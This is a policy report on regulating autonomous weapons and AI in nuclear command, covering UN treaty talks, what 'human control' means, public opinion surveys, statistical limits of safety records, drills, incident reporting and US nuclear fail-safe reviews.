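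The hardest disputes have been about definitions, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a looser definition might include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might exclude some weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Critics replied that a weapon's lethality depends on how it is used.

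In November 2026 the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop".

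Experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which regretted a missed opportunity. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts had already agreed on elements of an instrument before the conference. But the previous mandate also left the instrument's legal status open, so the new one mostly postpones the question that divides the experts.

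### What "human control" would forbid

Full human control means that a person with enough time, information and authority decides whether to use force. Most of the official texts are vaguer. Read literally, the Chinese-American statement forbids a launch only if a machine decides on it, so it would permit Perimeter, in which an officer made the final decision.

A rule that covers only the final decision would have prevented few of the failures in this history. People decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight PS752, and approved the strike on Minab. In these cases the error came earlier, in a misread display, a misaligned launcher or an old database entry. The F/A-18 is the clearest exception.

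Limits on the earlier steps are therefore more useful but harder to write. Annett and Giordano describe how people lose control gradually, without anyone breaking a rule. Software first offers analysis, then filters and ranks what people see, until the person who used to decide supervises choices that the software has already narrowed. Resolution 80/23 at least covers all of nuclear command and control, but it does not define "oversight", and RSIS names that definition as one of the main unsettled questions.

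The CCW experts are considering the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to Bruun and colleagues, most states accept it but disagree about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the laws of war already require human control and judgment, so a weapon without them would be unlawful today. The United States treats them as useful guidance on how to comply with the law. In its view, a state could defend a fully autonomous weapon by showing that it hits the right targets.

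The main weakness of any such rule is that compliance is hard to verify. An inspector can count missile silos but can't tell from outside whether a system requires an officer's approval or whether that approval is merely customary, and a software update could change that overnight. A state that threatens an automated response wants others to believe that no human is involved in the decision, but it can't easily prove that either.

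An unverifiable promise can still affect the government that makes it. An officer who objects to a new system can cite it, and a procurement office can write it into a contract. The promise would do more if states turned it into procedures that their own auditors could check, such as requiring officers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output. Even then, missiles travel so fast that people would have only a few minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, which limits human control with or without AI.

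### Binding rules or national discretion

Supporters of a treaty say that each state's own rules are too easy to change. The American changes of 2026 support this, since a president replaced his predecessor's policy just by signing a new one. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't protect civilians from it. The UN human rights office also fears that, without a ban, such weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals.

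A binding rule would also help after a failure. As Crootof pointed out, a state owes victims nothing for an accident that breaks no rule. If a treaty required human control, a state that deployed a weapon without it would be responsible for the consequences, even if nobody had intended any harm.

States that want to decide for themselves what to automate argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that one standard can't suit both a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting for people in a town. They add that if compliance can't be verified, a state that follows a rule might lose to one that breaks it. This is a strong argument against a general ban on military AI. It is much weaker against a ban on automatic nuclear launch, because a state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack. Launching a few minutes sooner gains it little, and a computer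 error could start a nuclear war.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, without the states that object, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons. A narrower agreement that those states would sign seems more valuable, at least for nuclear weapons, where a few governments own all the systems that matter. Such an agreement is more likely to come from the dialogue that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in November 2026 than from the General Assembly.

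### What the public will accept

Public opinion might push governments towards some limits but probably not others. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

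The autonomous system had the lowest average rating in every country. That rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89, so people in most countries were uneasy about the system without rejecting it. An attacking system would probably have scored lower than a defensive one. People found AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which is closer to what happened before Minab, more acceptable than the autonomous system.

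Survey respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought a powerful technology was dangerous to leave to rivals. But the survey asked about risks such as unemployment, voter manipulation and loss of control over people's lives, not about weapons hitting the wrong target.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested that risk more directly in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, using an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

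Opinions on autonomous weapons seem to depend partly on what people know about errors, and governments control much of that information. In the British experiments, the public thought an automated nuclear system was more likely to launch by mistake, but MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs had more faith in the tests a country would run before switching such a system on.

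## Testing the safeguards before the next failure

Militaries often judge a safeguard by whether it has failed yet. In March 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, which he took as proof that the command system was reliable. He also admitted that he couldn't really explain why it worked. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes both remarks. A run without failures is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

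### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial of a safeguard has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on possible missile threats. None led to a missile attack conference, the call that would have brought in the president. If a wrongly convened attack conference counts as a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 147, or about 2 per cent per conference. At about 98 conferences a year, the record is consistent with up to about two wrongly convened attack conferences a year.

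Adding the 3,703 routine conferences of the same period lowers the limit per conference to 0.08 per cent, but officers held more than 2,500 conferences a year in total, so the yearly limit is still about two failures. The yearly limit depends only on how long the system has gone without a failure. Hyten's 27 months are compatible with losing contact once every nine months. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once a century, an organisation would need 300 years without one.

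Most of the 147 conferences were also fairly easy tests, since officers dismissed the threat at the first stage. Only four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference. The approximation is too crude for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53 per cent on the failure rate, so the count alone can't rule out failure in half of these harder cases.

The true rate was probably far lower, because the officers had good reasons for rejecting the false alarms, such as sensors that had detected nothing. But that confidence comes from understanding how the checks work, and Hyten's admission suggests that commanders don't always understand them.

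Even the 2 per cent limit is less reliable when conditions change, because it assumes that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones. The American nuclear command network, which Hayes puts at more than 200 systems, is being modernised, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that some members of Congress doubt the Pentagon's ability to set priorities for that work. In testimony to Congress in April, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese shift towards launching on warning. If China's forces would once have waited out a false alarm, their past record is a poor guide to how they would respond to the next one.

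### Drills with contradictory data

Drills can test crews much more often than real alarms do, and the organisers can choose the hard cases. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater could not say whether officers could handle a real attack that began with stray data, and a good exercise would test this. The organisers would show a crew random missile counts, let the crew dismiss them, and a few minutes later show matching satellite and radar tracks. This would reveal both crews that believe every warning and crews that have learned to dismiss them all. Other exercises should end without an attack, so that crews don't learn to expect one.

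The nuclear tests that Hayes describes are instead meant to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. The armed services make these estimates under a 2020 Strategic Command instruction. Twice a year, Minuteman crews go through the steps of a launch and stop just before the missile would fire. The services also grade the radio link from airborne command posts to the missile sites, rating 99 per cent connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

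These tests are useful for deterrence, but they score crews only on valid orders, and a safeguard also has to stop false ones. Crews have to authenticate an order as one of the timed steps, but a crew that would also accept a convincing fake could still score perfectly.

Hayes thinks the results may also overstate how well the system would work in a war. The services measure the crews' reliability but leave it out of the weapon's reliability figure. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and executes the order 85 per cent of the time, the combined figure is 76.5 per cent. Peacetime tests also can't reproduce an attack that is destroying the communications network. Hayes fears that misplaced confidence could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but he gives no evidence of how presidents use such figures.

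### When the drill causes the alarm

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with testing or training, and so did the alarm of 6 June 1980 and Hawaii's false alert of 2018. If each exercise had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a real alert, a command that ran 50 exercises a year should expect one every 20 years on average.

One remedy is to run drills on separate equipment, as NORAD has been able to do since it built its test facility. But a drill there can't reveal a broken chip in the live system, so some tests have to use that system. The crew may not know that such a test is a drill, but somebody with the authority to stop it should. Engineers can also tag every simulated message so that outgoing lines reject it, and organisers can have a cancellation ready to send. If aircraft or missiles will move, the other side needs notice as well.

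### What to measure

The time to cancel a false alarm should be measured from the first false report until the last person who received it gets the correction. It helps to separate the time officers take to recognise the error from the time they take to tell everyone. In the false alarms of 3 June 1980 and in Hawaii, people recognised the error within minutes but took more than half an hour to finish dealing with it, so better sensors would have saved almost none of that time.

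To measure how often operators reject wrong advice, testers can plant errors in a practice run, such as outdated records of schools in a list of proposed targets. They also need to count how often operators reject correct advice, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors in a test, their true miss rate is probably below 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires them to catch about 300 without a miss. Testers would have to keep the practice list well away from the real one, just as simulated missiles have to stay off live displays, because someone could mistake the test data for real data.

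AI needs some measures of its own, and Hayes suggests false positive and false negative rates, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and the time people need to work with the software. He found none of these in the 2020 instruction, though Strategic Command may have revised it since.

### Reporting AI incidents

Drills cover only the failures people thought to rehearse, so organisations also need reports of failures in daily use. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages from its own computers. To avoid the same mistake with AI, CSET recommends that military units appoint responsible-AI officers, who would teach colleagues how a system works, document software flaws and user errors, and report incidents to a higher authority, much as units already report other mishaps. CSET also recommends testing operators involved in lethal operations, certifying units regularly, and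 sending performance data to data scientists and test specialists. Before the Minab strike, a responsible-AI officer might have noticed that some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

For the proposal to work, its definition of an incident would need to include any output that would have led to a wrong action if nobody had intervened. Militaries mostly classify mishaps by injuries and the cost of damage, which would miss a case where an analyst spots a wrong target and deletes it. The officer would also need a reporting line outside the unit, because few people want to send bad news about the commander who writes their appraisal. Headquarters shouldn't rank units by the number of incidents they report, since the unit with the most reports may just be the most honest. CSET argues for the idea by analogy with existing safety programmes and offers no trial showing that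 it works for AI.

The U.S. Code already requires the officials responsible for nuclear delivery systems and for nuclear command and control to assess those systems every two years. They must report any shortfalls to the defense secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal, and a new set of reports was due on 1 December 2026. The defense committees of Congress also get a yearly briefing, but by law its subject is strategy, plans and options, which needn't include near misses.

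The public mostly learns about military AI failures from journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that collects such stories. One page, *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, gathers articles from late 2025 about products of Anduril, an American defence company, including drones that crashed and unmanned boats that stopped responding. An AI system labels each article as an "incident", meaning that harm occurred, or a "hazard", meaning that it could have. It gave different labels to what appears to be the same article on two news sites. Such a monitor is better than nothing, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many failures went unreported or how many flights succeeded.

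Governments may start to tell each other more about AI incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for superintelligence), according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). American officials had earlier proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. The agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it, and it is unclear whether a faulty warning or targeting system would count as an SI incident.

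### The American fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent check of the safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Berghofer (2025) points out in *Guarding the unthinkable* that the United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind.

| | First review, 1990–92 | Second review, finished in 2024 |
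|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set it up after Senator Sam Nunn pressed for it | Congress ordered it in the defence act for 2022 |
| Scope | Command and control, locks and self-destruct devices for weapons, and ways to reduce the risk of accidental war | Nuclear weapons, command and control, and the systems for missile warning and attack assessment |
| Public record | A heavily redacted report | Its scope and the fact that it took place |
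| Known results | Coded locks on submarine missiles | Apparently none |

Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the first review. Its members heard from experts outside government, used red teams to attack their own conclusions, and considered dissenting views. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the commission with more than 50 steps, but outsiders can trace very few of them.

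The best-documented result is the coded locks, which the navy finished adding to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The Initiative also found one public statement that the Pentagon had clarified some procedures for emergency messages. Other recommendations resemble ideas in a November 1991 Pentagon paper, but the review was still under way then, so either could have influenced the other.

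A coded lock stops a crew from launching without authority, but it does nothing about a false alarm that persuades a president to send the code. The commission also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch, which could help in that case. But an enemy who obtained the destruct signal could disarm the country by destroying its missiles in flight. Almost nothing is public about what the commission recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

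The second review is more relevant to false alarms because it covered the warning systems. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* had urged Congress to oversee the review and check its results. By October 2025, the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about it, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not been briefed. The Biden administration had announced the review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. A new edition would have been a natural place to report the results, but the Pentagon doesn't plan to write one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

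Even a good review goes out of date as technology changes. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but that both assumptions may fail for AI. NTI campaigns for these reviews, so it has reason to stress their urgency. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) argues that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. If so, there is still time to decide how to test AI for nuclear operations. The European Leadership Network (2024) suggests that governments start by asking how thoroughly their reviews simulate cyberattacks on new technology in command and warning systems.

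Reviewers can also be too easily satisfied. Hart and Goldwater recorded that in 1980, less than a year after test data set off the November alarm, a contractor auditing NORAD's software reported a preliminary finding that the procedures for controlling tests appeared excellent. NORAD may well have improved its procedures by then, but a drill would have been better evidence than an audit of documents.

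### Secrecy and learning

Militaries have good reasons to keep some test results secret. An enemy who knew how often a radio link fails, or which signals fool a satellite, could use that in an attack. Strategic Command even withheld unclassified parts of its testing instruction because readers might combine them to work out something classified.

But secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who could fix them. Outsiders can't tell whether the services run enough launch tests to support their estimates, because Strategic Command has redacted the number required. Secrecy limits research on methods too. According to *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, could publish only an abridged version of a study on estimating the risk of nuclear war.

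Governments can be more open about their safeguards without revealing much sensitive information. France describes its nuclear safeguards in its defence code, including the separation between the people who secure the weapons and those who would use them, and it reports to parliament. Berghofer found that Britain has no single public document describing its safeguards, and that its parliament had discussed the subject only once in recent years. An independent review for the US Department of Defense (2014) is now public. The reviewers visited American nuclear forces at home and in Europe and listened to the people who operate them.

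Other nuclear-armed states may find it easier to review their safeguards than to publish the results. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that NTI and its partners have held workshops with non-governmental organisations in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, and that in February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. A state can review its safeguards without a treaty or inspectors. Its rivals would then have to take the results on trust, but even a secret review could make a mistaken launch less likely.

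The investigation of the 1980 alarms is a useful precedent for publishing more. On 20 June the Senate asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and on 9 October they delivered a classified and an unclassified report. The unclassified report gave the number of conferences of each kind, the cause of the June alarms and the planned repairs. The conference counts seem to have had little value to a Soviet planner, but without them nobody outside the government could have calculated how weak the clean record was as evidence.
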